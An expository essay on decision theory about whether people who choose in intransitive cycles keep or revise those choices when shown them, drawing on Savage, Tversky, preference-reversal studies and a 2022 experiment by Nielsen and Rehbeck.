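# Do people stand by their intransitive choices when shown them?

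## Cycles of choice and what it means to stand by them

Transitivity is the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Most major theories of rational choice include it, but some people choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Since the 1960s, some researchers have shown people such choices, or the rule the choices break, and let them change the choices, reject the rule or do nothing.

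How people respond when shown their intransitive choices bears on a dispute among three views. The first is that the choices were mistakes, which people disown when they see them. The second is that some people violate transitivity deliberately and have reasons for it. The third is that people who revise a choice in this setting form a new preference rather than uncover an old one. The answer matters to anyone who infers what people value from what they choose, because it affects which choices to count.

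### Preference, transitivity and a cycle

In most of this literature, a person prefers A to B if she would take A when she had to choose between the two. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) chose this definition in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, because he wanted decisions to determine what counts as a preference and distrusted answers to introspective questions. He recognized that a person who does not care which option she gets must still take one, so her choice reveals no preference. To detect such indifference, he proposed adding a tiny bonus to one option and seeing whether her choice follows the bonus, as it would if she were indifferent. He admitted that this assumes the tester knows what counts as tiny.

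In theories of rational choice, an axiom is a rule that a person's choices must satisfy. Transitivity is one such axiom, and a set of choices that violates it is called a cycle.

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave an example from hiring. An employer cares far more about intelligence than about experience, but he knows that test scores are unreliable. He therefore ignores differences of three points or less, and in those cases takes the more experienced applicant. Here are three applicants with numbers made up to fit:

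| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A and B are only three points apart, so the employer takes A, who has more experience. For the same reason he takes B over C. But C scores six points higher than A, which is more than he is willing to ignore, so he takes C over A. Each decision looks sensible alone, but together they form a cycle.

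The employer now has no best applicant. Whichever one he hires, he would rather have another. If he compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the order of the comparisons decides who gets the job: starting with A and B ends with C, starting with B and C ends with A, and starting with C and A ends with B. No one can give the applicants scores that match his choices either, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Transitivity rules all of this out. Savage proved from his version of the axiom that any finite set of options contains at least one to which the person prefers no other.

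### How little one cycle proves

Three pairs with two possible answers each make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice. Six of these are rankings of the three options. The other two are cycles: A over B, B over C, C over A, and the reverse. Someone who flips a coin for every answer will therefore produce a cycle one time in four. Over five separate triples, she has about a 76 percent chance of producing at least one.

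Most people choose more consistently than a coin flip would, but they still make mistakes. Suppose that a person ranks A above B above C, and that she answers each question wrongly with probability *e*, independently of the others. She produces a cycle if she errs only on A against C, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*)², or if she errs on both of the other pairs and gets that one right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*). The total probability is *e*(1 − *e*). So although her preferences contain no cycle, her choices will form one 9 percent of the time if she errs on one question in ten, and 16 percent of the time if she errs on one in five.

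So a cycle observed once is weak evidence that someone's preferences are intransitive. For this sort of reason, Tversky asked his participants about each pair of gambles twenty times over five weekly sessions. Even so, *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which reconsidered his data and those of more than 20 other studies, found much of the evidence consistent with transitive preferences.

Cycles can also be fairly rare among participants who weren't selected for making them. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people chose between ways of dividing a budget, and 69 (91 percent) made no cycle in any group of choices. Random choices would avoid a cycle 75 percent of the time with a single triple of options, and less often with several. But only 26 of the 76 kept the same ranking when the researchers transformed the options, so a person can avoid cycles within each set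 of options without having one stable ranking behind her choices.

### Which choice was wrong

If the employer's cycle is not a slip, and he sees it and wants to get rid of it, he can reverse any one of his three choices. The ranking he ends up with depends on which one he reverses.

| Choice he reverses | Ranking he ends with | Who gets the job |
|---|---|---|
| A over B becomes B over A | B, C, A | B |
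| B over C becomes C over B | C, A, B | C |
| C over A becomes A over C | A, B, C | A |

Each repair changes one answer and gives the job to a different applicant. Transitivity gives no reason to choose one repair over the others. The employer may have his own reason, such as trusting the comparison of C with A most because only those two scores differ by more than he attributes to error. That reason comes from his knowledge of tests, not from transitivity, and it still leaves two of the three rankings open.

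Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, make this point against economists who want to correct people's choices for them. These economists would need to know which of the choices came from faulty thinking, and finding a cycle does not reveal that.

### Four things a person can do when shown a cycle

Many of the experiments include a revision stage, in which people see their earlier choices again and may change them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) sorted people's responses at this stage into four kinds. Anyone who has accepted transitivity and then sees a cycle in her own choices could respond in any of these ways.

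- She can change a choice so that the conflict ends. This suggests that the cycle was a mistake, meaning a violation that a person gives up once she sees the axiom and the choices together. It does not show that her new ranking is the one she held all along, since she might have made up her mind on the spot. She may also have changed her answer because she guessed that the experimenter wanted her to (a demand effect), or because people often answer differently the second time, cycle or no cycle.

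- She can reject the rule and keep her choices. If she has understood the rule, this is an intentional violation: she has seen the conflict, she keeps the choices, and she does not endorse the axiom. She may have misread the rule, though, or she may accept it nearly everywhere and object only to this application. Savage imagined a man who seldom slips in logic and who says that the axioms simply go against his taste. He did not see how he could refute such a man, and could only describe his own discomfort at breaking them.

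- She can leave the conflict alone, keeping the choices while still saying that she wants to follow the rule. This is the hardest response to read. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect plain effort, since she has already thought about these choices once and thinking again costs time. She may not see how the rule applies to her choices. Or the options may be so close in her eyes that she does not mind which ranking she ends up with.

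- She can change something and stay inconsistent. With a single cycle of three choices this is harder than it sounds. Reversing any one or any two of the choices ends the cycle, so she has to reverse all three, which gives her the same loop backwards. Nielsen and Rehbeck also put here the person who changes her choices and gives up the rule at the same time. Confusion would explain either, but somebody who did both may have rethought the whole problem.

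### Savage's reversal

The most famous revision of this kind concerned a different axiom, and the person who made it was the man who had proposed the axiom. In May 1952 Savage presented his theory at a symposium in Paris. Over lunch, as Dietrich and colleagues retell it, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose between some lotteries. A lottery, here, is an option that pays stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. Savage later laid these ones out as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

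| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Allais asked people to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. Savage took Gamble 1 because half a million dollars for certain seemed better to him than a gamble with a small risk of winning nothing. He took Gamble 4 because its prize is five times as large as Gamble 3's and the chance of winning is nearly the same. Many people choose as he did.

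These two choices violate independence, the axiom that someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third lottery. Savage relied on a closely related axiom, the sure-thing principle. It implies that a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won, should buy it without waiting for the result.

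To see the conflict, look at tickets 12 to 100. They pay the same under Gambles 1 and 2, and they pay the same under Gambles 3 and 4, so they cannot be a reason for either choice. Cover that column, and Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. The algebra comes out the same way. Let U(x) be the value that a person sets on winning x dollars, and suppose that she ranks lotteries by the average of U, weighted by the probabilities. Taking Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 then requires, once 0.89 × U(500,000) comes off both sides,

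0.11 × U(500,000) > 0.10 × U(2,500,000) + 0.01 × U(0).

Taking Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 requires the opposite inequality, and no values of U can satisfy both.

Savage resolved the matter by considering only tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, both situations come down to whether to give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he would not, so he kept Gamble 1 and moved from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in doing so he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks trifling. The temptation ends when the man realizes that he would never spend that much on a radio for a car he already owned.

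The principle required only that the two choices match, so a bolder person could instead have kept Gamble 4 and moved from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage says he relied on his own taste here. He also says that he still felt drawn to his original pair of choices, and that anyone who keeps such a pair after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. Dietrich and colleagues find his reasoning coherent but deny that it helps economists identify errors in other people's choices.

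He was more confident about cycles. When someone pointed out to him that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on learning that some of his beliefs contradicted each other, and he found it easy to reverse one of the three. He wrote that at least one of them "is not a preference at all, at any rate ...". The words "not any more" leave it open whether he had discovered something about his preferences or changed them.

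### Gilboa's test

Savage was reporting on himself, but the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa, in *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), proposes a test that anyone could apply to anyone. A way of behaving is rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Regret counts against the behavior only if it comes from the analysis, not from new facts, so a gambler who regrets a bet because it lost may still have been rational. Gilboa's own example is a person with cyclical preferences whose cycle a theorist points out to her.

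On this definition, rationality varies from person to person, and one cannot tell from choices alone whether someone is rational. One has to explain the theory to the person and find out whether she minds having violated it. Gilboa notes that one can sometimes do this by giving her the same problem before and after the explanation, as a revision stage does.

He defines the word this way for a practical reason. Experiments have shown people breaking every axiom of the classical theory, and theorists must decide whether to change the theory or teach it. If people want to change their choices after hearing the explanation, teaching makes sense because it helps them decide better by their own standards. If they don't, they will go on choosing as before, and the theory will have failed both to describe their choices and to guide them.

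Gilboa notes an odd consequence of his test. Two people break independence in Allais's problem, and a theorist explains the axiom to both. By the test, the one who understands and wants to change her choice behaved irrationally, while the one who does not understand behaved rationally. Gilboa accepts this because he wants the word "rational" to help theorists and the people they advise talk to each other, not to measure intelligence. But it makes experiments hard to interpret, because anyone who leaves a cycle unchanged passes the test, whether from conviction, boredom or incomprehension. Nielsen and Rehbeck also record whether people still want the rule, so they can at least distinguish those who reject it from those who say they accept it but change nothing.

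Theorists often regard transitivity as more basic than independence. Gilboa thinks they cannot settle this by theory alone, because it depends on which axioms people accept once they understand them. He expects that the answer could differ with education, profession or culture.

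## The view that cycles are mistakes, and the interviews behind it

Gilboa leaves it to experiments to show which axioms people accept once they understand them. Those who regard cycles as mistakes expect such experiments to show that nearly everyone accepts transitivity, and that anyone who sees she has chosen in a cycle will want to get out of it. Savage took this view, and so did the economist Jacob Marschak and the decision analyst Howard Raiffa. They thought of a cycle as something like an error in addition. A shopper who gets her total wrong has not rejected arithmetic, and she corrects the total when someone shows her the line she misread.

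On this view, cycles are mistakes, and they don't refute transitivity any more than pupils' errors refute arithmetic. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky call the plausibility of transitivity self-evident, but they grant that most people sometimes choose in cycles. They suggest that a person's tastes may have changed between choices, that her choices may be partly random, or that she may be balancing several attributes. In the first two cases, she need never have held a cycle of preferences. The third is harder to dismiss, because the employer with the unreliable test scores was balancing attributes and would do so again tomorrow.

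Savage qualified the comparison with arithmetic. He held that preferences, being subjective, cannot be wrong in one important sense but can be wrong in "a different, more subtle sense." Nielsen and Rehbeck later designed an experiment to detect mistakes of this second kind. The comparison is still imperfect, because a sum has only one right answer and the employer could repair his cycle in three ways.

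If cycles were careless slips, one would also expect them to run in both directions about equally often. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, describes a study from 1954 in which they did not. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
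| x | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| y | Intelligent | Very good looking | Poor |
| z | Fairly intelligent | Good looking | Rich |

All 17 students who chose in a cycle chose x over y, y over z and z over x. If each direction had been equally likely, the chance of all 17 cycles going in the same direction would have been about one in 65,000. May proposed that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three attributes, a rule that produces exactly this cycle.

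This is evidence against carelessness, but the students could still have been mistaken. A pupil who always forgets to carry the one gets sums wrong in the same direction, and she will still want to correct them. The direction of the cycles doesn't show whether the students would have kept their choices after seeing that they formed a cycle, which is the question that matters here.

### The argument from exploitation

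Another argument for transitivity does not depend on interviews. Suppose a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that she owns A. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and a dollar. She prefers C, so she pays. He then offers her B for C and another dollar, and after that A for B and a third dollar. She now owns A again but has lost three dollars, and he can start over. Tversky calls such a person a "money-pump", and Luce (1990), in *Rational Versus Plausible Accounting Equivalences in Preference Judgments*, describes this as the standard argument for transitivity.

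Luce thinks the money-pump argument works best for strict preferences and is much less sure about indifference. In his example, which Fishburn repeats, a man likes his coffee without sugar but cannot tell one cup from another that has a single grain more. A trader could swap his cup for free, one grain at a time, until he had a cup he disliked, and then charge him for an unsweetened one. But the man has no reason to accept the free swaps, so he can easily avoid the loss.

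Even if the woman's preferences are strict, the trader can keep taking her money only under several conditions. She must care enough about each exchange to pay for it. Her preferences must stay the same as she grows poorer, and they must not depend on what she just gave up. She must consider each offer alone, without asking where the series of trades is heading. The options she rejected must also remain available, and Tversky points out that in ordinary life they often don't. Someone who gives up x for y and then y for z is usually committed to z, and may never compare it with x.

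Fishburn agrees that being a money pump is irrational, but he objects that the story adds strategy and deception to a plain question about which of two things someone prefers. He finds it hard to imagine a sensible person continuing to trade once she understood the scheme. She could refuse the third trade and keep all three preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit likewise argue that people who choose in cycles are not always penalized, and that a penalty would not prove the cycle irrational.

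Fishburn also thinks that the argument overlooks some ways of choosing. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no favorite among the three, but she may have a favorite among the lotteries that assign her one of them. Let φ(X, Y) measure how strongly she prefers X to Y, with φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y), and suppose that she judges a lottery by averaging these strengths. If all three preferences are equally strong, then φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. Compare a draw that gives her each option with probability one third against simply having A:

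⅓ φ(A, A) + ⅓ φ(B, A) + ⅓ φ(C, A) = ⅓(0) + ⅓(−1) + ⅓(1) = 0.

She is indifferent between the draw and each of A, B and C, so she has no reason to pay to give it up. The employer in the earlier example could choose his applicant by lot for the same reason. But the draw protects her only until it takes place. If she draws A, she will again prefer C, and the trader can again charge her to switch.

The argument is stronger when someone profits from leading people through a series of small steps. Tversky describes a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. So do another $47 for a radio and another $64 for power brakes. He ends up with every accessory at a price of $2,593, and then realizes that he would rather have the simplest car than pay $504 for the extras. This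 buyer has reason to distrust the small steps, because at each one he ignored a sum that he does care about. May's students had no such reason to distrust any of their three choices.

A cycle can cost people money in certain circumstances, and some of them would welcome a warning. But that doesn't show whether they would then disown their choices.

### MacCrimmon's executives

In *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, MacCrimmon (1968) examined whether business executives stood by choices that violated a set of axioms essentially the same as Savage's. He had already studied the executives' decisions for a 1965 doctoral thesis. He gave them problems that tempted people to violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them afterwards and let them change their answers. The study was an early example of a revision stage, although it took the form of a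 conversation.

In their review of the field, *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) write that discussion easily led executives who had violated various axioms to see "the error of their ways". On transitivity in particular, Tversky cites the thesis as some evidence that people who face their own cycles tend to change their choices to fit the rule. He does not report how many executives made cycles, how many of those changed a choice, or which choice they changed. Slovic and colleagues give no numbers either.

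The result is what Savage would have predicted, and it came from experienced people who make decisions for a living. But an executive who hears from a researcher that his answers conflict, and then discusses them with that researcher, can easily guess what a sensible person is supposed to do next. Slovic and Tversky objected in 1974 that this procedure put pressure on the executives to accept the axioms. It is therefore hard to tell from a changed answer whether an executive recognized a mistake or gave in to the pressure.

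Without counts for each axiom, a reader also cannot tell whether the executives gave up cycles as readily as other violations, such as the kind Allais elicited from Savage. Nielsen and Rehbeck group MacCrimmon's study with early experiments that collected only part of what is needed to identify a mistake, asked only about particular problems, or did not pay people for their answers. According to Slovic and colleagues, later data weakened MacCrimmon's confidence in many of the key axioms, and he came to think the theory should be re-examined.

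### What Tversky's participants said

The fullest record of people talking about their own cycles comes from the interviews Tversky held after his experiments. In one experiment, eight Harvard undergraduates chose between gambles, and each could win money by playing one of the gambles he had chosen. In the other, 15 undergraduates chose between hypothetical applicants to a college, and their choices did not affect their pay. Tversky had picked both groups from larger ones because their answers in a first session suggested they would choose in cycles.

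One of the gamblers said that when two gambles differed only a little, he took the one with the larger prize, and when they differed a lot, he took the one with the better chance of winning. Tversky found that this described the man's choices well. He asked the man whether this method might lead to intransitivities, and the man said he did not think so but was not sure. Tversky then explained transitivity to the participants in this experiment, who said they had not paid it special attention but were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

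None of the students who had chosen between applicants realized they had made cycles. A few emphatically denied that they could have and asked to see the experimenter's record. One student, after seeing his intransitive choices, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky then explained the rule the experiment was built around, in which an employer ignores small differences in ability. The student called this a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably made some decisions that way.

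Tversky reports that the vast majority of those he interviewed said that people are transitive and should be. This supports an important part of the mistake view, since even people who had just violated the rule endorsed it. But the evidence comes from at most 23 people, all undergraduates. Those who endorsed the rule also believed that they had followed it, so it is not clear that they would still accept it if they had to change a choice.

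The student who said that he must have made a mistake wanted his choices to be transitive, but he also approved of a method that makes them intransitive. This is unlike an arithmetic mistake, since someone who adds up a column wrongly does not usually approve of the method that gave the wrong total. He could have resolved the conflict by giving up the method, by accepting an occasional cycle because the method is quick and sensible, or by using the method everywhere except in the few cases where it goes wrong. Tversky did not ask him to choose among these, or ask the participants to revise anything. The interviews therefore show what the participants thought of transitivity, but not whether they would have stood by their choices.

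Tversky explained their confidence by saying that college students, at least, think of transitivity as a logical principle and of a violation as an error of reasoning, so they are unlikely to admit to consistent cycles. A person can also attribute a single cycle to a change of taste. Savage would expect students to see the rule as a matter of logic, but a student who thinks that only a muddled person would violate it has a motive to deny the cycle or call it a slip, whatever he actually prefers. Talking to a professor who has just explained the rule could strengthen that motive.

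The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argue that people are unaware of what influences their judgments, so researchers should not rely on their explanations. Slovic and colleagues think this argument may go too far, because researchers on choice have often found that such reports match theoretical predictions and other data. The gambler, for example, described his method accurately, but he was wrong about whether it would make him intransitive. His report is therefore good evidence of how he chose but poor evidence of whether he would give up his method.

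Instead of interviewing people, an experimenter can give them written rules and ask how much they agree. MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson did this in 1979, asking participants to rate each rule from 0 to 10. Written ratings spare people the embarrassment of defending an answer in front of a researcher, and they allow for degrees of agreement. The participants also made choices in decision problems, so MacCrimmon and Larsson could compare their ratings with their choices. This comparison can identify someone who rates a rule highly and breaks it, but it can't show whether she broke the rule without noticing or likes it in general and would make an exception for that problem. To find that out, an experimenter has to show her the conflict.

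### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) found a different kind of contradiction in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*. Participants chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. People who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one, an inconsistency called a preference reversal. Across three experiments, Lichtenstein and Slovic varied whether participants named a selling price or a buying price and whether they actually played the bets or received an hourly wage.

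Fishburn gives an example that he tried informally on several groups:

| Bet | Prize | Chance of winning | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | $30 | 90 percent | about $25 |
| q | $100 | 30 percent | about $27 |

Most people he asked chose p over q, but they wanted about $2 more for q than for p. According to Luce, between a third and a half of the participants in such experiments choose the safer bet but price the riskier one appreciably higher.

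A reversal looks like a cycle if a price means what it seems to mean, namely the sum that the person finds exactly as good as the bet. She then prefers q to $26.50, since q is worth $27 to her, and she prefers $25.50 to p, since p is worth only $25. She also prefers $26.50 to $25.50. Together with her choice of p over q, this gives

p over q, q over $26.50, $26.50 over $25.50, and $25.50 over p,

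which is a cycle of four options.

To explain the inconsistency, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward to allow for the chance of losing. People usually adjust too little, so they price the bet with the large prize too high. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point, and the size of the prize matters less. If this is right, it gives a reason to distrust the price of the bet with the large prize more than the choice, which a cycle alone does not. Even so, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that one need not call the behavior irrational.

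They also questioned some of the people who had reversed, and some of these held to both answers. This is a problem for the view that people correct a contradiction as soon as they see it. But it is not yet evidence that these people stood by a cycle, because the cycle above depends on treating a stated price as a choice, and the person never chose between q and $26.50.

One can find out by asking her. Suppose that she has chosen p over q and priced them at $25 and $27, and that she must now choose between each bet and a certain $26. Her answers can come out in four ways:

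| Choice between p and $26 | Choice between q and $26 | Do her choices form a cycle? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | q | Yes | Her choices agree with both prices |
| $26 | $26 | No | She priced q too high |
| p | q | No | She priced p too low |
| p | $26 | No | She priced q too high and p too low |

Only the first combination breaks transitivity. In the others, her choices fit a ranking, and the inconsistency comes from how she priced the bets. Luce reports that several groups of researchers, including Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman in 1990, had raised considerable doubt about whether people's stated prices match the choices they would make. He concludes that if the doubt is justified, preference reversals give no reason to abandon transitivity, but theorists will need a separate account of how people set prices.

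So a person who lowers her price for q after being told that she has reversed may not have given up a cycle. A person who keeps both answers may likewise be standing by transitive choices and a price that measures something else, such as how much she would hope to get for the bet. Questioning people about reversals tests whether they want their prices and choices to agree, not whether they want their choices to be transitive.

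Many economists at first suspected that reversals came from careless experiments, and they tried to eliminate the reversals with tighter controls and stronger incentives for participants to think hard. Fishburn reviews these attempts and concludes that reversals are not a product of casual experiments or unmotivated participants. He sees nothing unreasonable in a reversal like the one above, in which the price of the riskier bet does not exceed the most that the safer bet can pay. The persistence of reversals is evidence that they are not slips of attention, since more care should reduce such slips. It is weaker evidence about whether people would disown them, because a well-paid participant who thinks hard may still not see that two of her answers conflict.

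### Trading against people who reverse

Some experimenters also made people pay for their reversals. With the prices above, a trader could buy p from a woman for $25, sell her q for $27, and then let her swap q for p, which she prefers. She would end up with the bet she started with and $2 less. This works only if she is willing to buy a bet at the price she would sell it for, and many people are not.

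In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien reported that trading of this sort made reversals smaller in dollar terms but not much less frequent. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that reversals largely disappeared after people had lost money to a trader a few times. Supporters of the mistake view can point out that many of these participants adjusted after seeing how much real money their answers cost them, without anyone lecturing them about rationality.

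What they had learned is less clear. A woman who loses $2 might review her answers, decide that q was never worth $27 to her, and lower the price. She might still feel that q is worth $27 and lower the price only to keep the trader from profiting. Or she might give up her choice of p, although she would still rather play it. All three end the losses, but only in the first has she plainly recognized a mistake. Reversals that become smaller but stay about as frequent are what we would expect from people protecting themselves, because the trader's profit on each round is the gap between the two prices. Cutting that gap from $2 to 10 cents removes nearly all of the loss but leaves the reversal in place.

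Gilboa's test for rationality has the same problem. It depends on whether regret comes from an analysis or from new facts, and a loss to a trader brings both. The woman learns that her answers conflict, and also that somebody in the room is taking advantage of them. An experimenter could separate the two by explaining the conflict without trading on it, or by removing the trader, offering her the same bets again and seeing whether she gives the same answers as before.

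## The 2022 experiment that paid people to choose their own rules

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked each participant whether she wanted to follow a rule, and her answer could affect her pay. She then made choices that could break the rule. If she broke a rule she had chosen, they explained the conflict to her, but they did not exploit it through trades or argue for either the rule or her other choices.

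Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation of an axiom as a mistake, whatever its cause, if the person would give it up once she understood it. Her attention may have wandered, comparing lotteries may have tired her, or her answers may be partly random. To identify a mistake, an experimenter has to know whether the person wants her choices to satisfy the axiom, whether they do, and what she does on learning that they don't. Nielsen and Rehbeck collected this information in three stages, which took their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about an hour in total.

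### Choosing a rule

Participants first decided, for each of 18 rules, whether they wanted the rule to choose for them or preferred to choose for themselves. Nielsen and Rehbeck drew each rule as a picture with a colored circle for each lottery. The circles could stand for any lotteries that paid between $0 and $30, and participants did not know which. In the picture for transitivity, a person picks one color over a second and the second over a third, and the rule then picks the first over the third for that person.

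Suppose a participant has selected transitivity and a dice roll picks this decision for payment. She chooses lottery A over B and B over C. Under the rule, A is then chosen over C for her, and she plays A. Without the rule, she would have chosen between A and C herself.

The instructions told participants to select only rules that would always be best for them, so someone who accepts transitivity but would make exceptions should turn it down. Nielsen and Rehbeck admit that this holds only if choosing takes no effort. A person who finds choosing tiring might accept a rule that suits her nearly every time. A person who approves of transitivity and expects to follow it anyway loses almost nothing by turning the rule down. So selecting the rule is good evidence that someone at least mostly agrees with it, while turning it down is weak evidence that she disagrees. Nielsen and Rehbeck regard selection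 as a demanding test, because people generally dislike having choices made for them.

### The control axioms

Only six of the 18 rules were axioms that theorists defend. Six were fillers about unrelated lotteries, which made it harder to notice how the others were connected. The other six were control axioms, each a deliberately unappealing reversal of one of the real ones. The control for transitivity selects C over A for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C, which creates a cycle. In the example above, the participant would have played C, the lottery she had just rejected in favor of B.

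Nielsen and Rehbeck included the control axioms to learn how many people would accept any rule an experimenter offered, not to prove that transitivity is more attractive than its reverse, which they consider obvious. If participants select transitivity because it seems to come from an authority, because they like rules or because they want to avoid a decision, they have the same reasons to select its control. The two rules also look alike on the screen and apply to the same lotteries, so a confusing picture should affect both.

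Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge some of the controls' limits. They wanted neutral rules for comparison but could not construct them, so the share of people who select an axiom is hard to interpret except in comparison with the option of choosing for oneself. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) repeat a criticism that silly rules make the real ones look artificially attractive.

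The controls also detect only participants who would accept any rule to please the experimenter. A participant who wants to please but can tell a sensible rule from a silly one will select transitivity and turn down its control, just as someone who sincerely holds the axiom would. The instructions may have helped participants tell such rules apart by showing one sample rule that they "probably wouldn't want to select" and another that many people would find desirable, although neither was among the rules under study.

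### Choosing lotteries, then looking again

In the next stage, participants made 33 choices among lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck adapted these choices from earlier experiments in which people had often broken the axioms. The choices that could form a cycle appeared on separate screens in random order, so participants would have had to remember their earlier answers to notice one.

In the revision stage that followed, a participant who had selected transitivity and then broken it saw a separate screen for each conflict. The screen showed the rule beside the conflicting choices, with her original answers highlighted and a short explanation of why the rule implied a different choice. She could change any of the lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. The wording was neutral, and the instructions said she was "under no obligation" to make her choices and the rules agree. Participants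 saw six such screens on average, with a range of none to 22.

Nielsen and Rehbeck say that the screen had no default direction, meaning it did not favor changing the lotteries over giving up the rule. But participants who clicked nothing kept everything as it was, which was itself a default.

Everyone received $7 for taking part. One decision, drawn at random from the whole experiment, determined the rest of their pay. Total pay averaged about $14.

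| Stage | What the participant decides | What happens if the dice pick that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether each rule should choose for her | She makes the choices that the rule takes as given, the rule or she herself makes the remaining one, and she plays the resulting lottery |
| Lotteries | Which lottery she prefers in each of 33 problems | She plays the lottery that she chose |
| Revision | Whether to change a rule, a lottery choice, both or neither | The same as above, using her revised answer |

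A revised answer did not erase the original one, which could still count for payment. Participants therefore had a reason to take both seriously.

Before revising anything, participants also ranked the axioms they had selected against a $1 bonus. Those who put transitivity above the dollar would rather have their revised choices count than take the money. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck, 48 percent did so, and transitivity had the best average rank of the six axioms, though by a small margin. So about half did not value the chance to correct a cycle at $1. The sum was not trivial, since the expected payments of the lotteries within a problem differed by less than $1.75 on average.

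### What people did with their cycles

Of the 110 participants, 83 percent (about 91 people) selected transitivity and 11 percent (about 12) selected its control. Of those who selected transitivity, 43 percent (about 39) went on to break it. They committed 41 violations in total, so hardly anyone broke the rule twice.

The totals below are sums of the response counts Nielsen and Rehbeck give for each question, except in the row for the transitivity control, which uses the percentages in their article. The last column includes people who both changed their lottery choices and gave up the rule.

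| Rule broken | Violations | Changed choices to comply | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict | Changed, but still in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 27 (66%) | 2 (5%) | 7 (17%) | 5 (12%) |
| Control for transitivity | 22 | 0 (0%) | 11 (50%) | 5 (23%) | 6 (27%) |
| Independence | 96 | 33 (34%) | 15 (16%) | 45 (47%) | 3 (3%) |
| Control for independence | 29 | 7 (24%) | 8 (28%) | 11 (38%) | 3 (10%) |
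| All six axioms | 468 | 218 (47%) | 59 (13%) | 175 (37%) | 16 (3%) |

When people saw that their lottery choices had broken transitivity, they changed the choices to fit the rule two thirds of the time (27 cases) and gave up the rule only twice. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the original choices in those 27 cases as mistakes, because a person knows more when she revises than when she first chose. In the other two cases, they would say the mistake was choosing the rule. Those two cases are the most interesting to anyone who thinks some intransitive choices are deliberate, because the person saw the conflict, kept her choices and stopped endorsing the rule.

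With only 41 violations, the estimates are imprecise. If each violation were an independent draw from a large population of similar conflicts, the standard 95 percent intervals would be about 50 to 78 percent for the share that people resolve by complying with the rule, 1 to 16 percent for the share they resolve by giving it up, and 9 to 31 percent for the share they leave alone. The data are therefore compatible with as many as one person in six giving up transitivity on seeing their own cycle, but hard to reconcile with most people doing so.

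In a second version of the experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck charged participants $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. People who had selected transitivity as a rule violated it 40 times. They changed their lottery choices to comply in 30 cases, left the conflict alone in nine, and in one case changed something without resolving it. Nobody simply gave up the rule, but anyone who did would presumably have been charged the $1, so we can learn little from this. Across both versions, people changed their lottery choices to comply in 57 of 81 cases, or 70 percent, with an interval from about 60 to 79 percent.

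Neither version shows which choice was wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not analyze whether people moved toward safer or riskier lotteries. They had picked the problems to provoke violations and thought the direction of the changes would not generalize.

### How much the control adds

The evidence for a contrast with the control for transitivity is weaker than it first looks. People who had broken the control never changed their lottery choices to fit it, and half the time they gave it up.

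Nielsen and Rehbeck's article and its online appendix classify three of the 22 responses differently. In the article, nobody changed their lottery choices to comply with the control, and six responses fall in the last column. In the appendix, three people did, and three responses fall in the last column. Even by the appendix's count, people complied with the control in 14 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for transitivity.

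The 22 violations also came from only about 12 people. The control rule requires cyclical choices, so anyone who selected it and then chose transitively broke it. Two sets of lottery choices tested the rule, which gave these people about 24 chances to break it, and they did so 22 times. The comparison therefore depends on about a dozen people, who were unusual in having asked an experimenter to make their choices cyclical.

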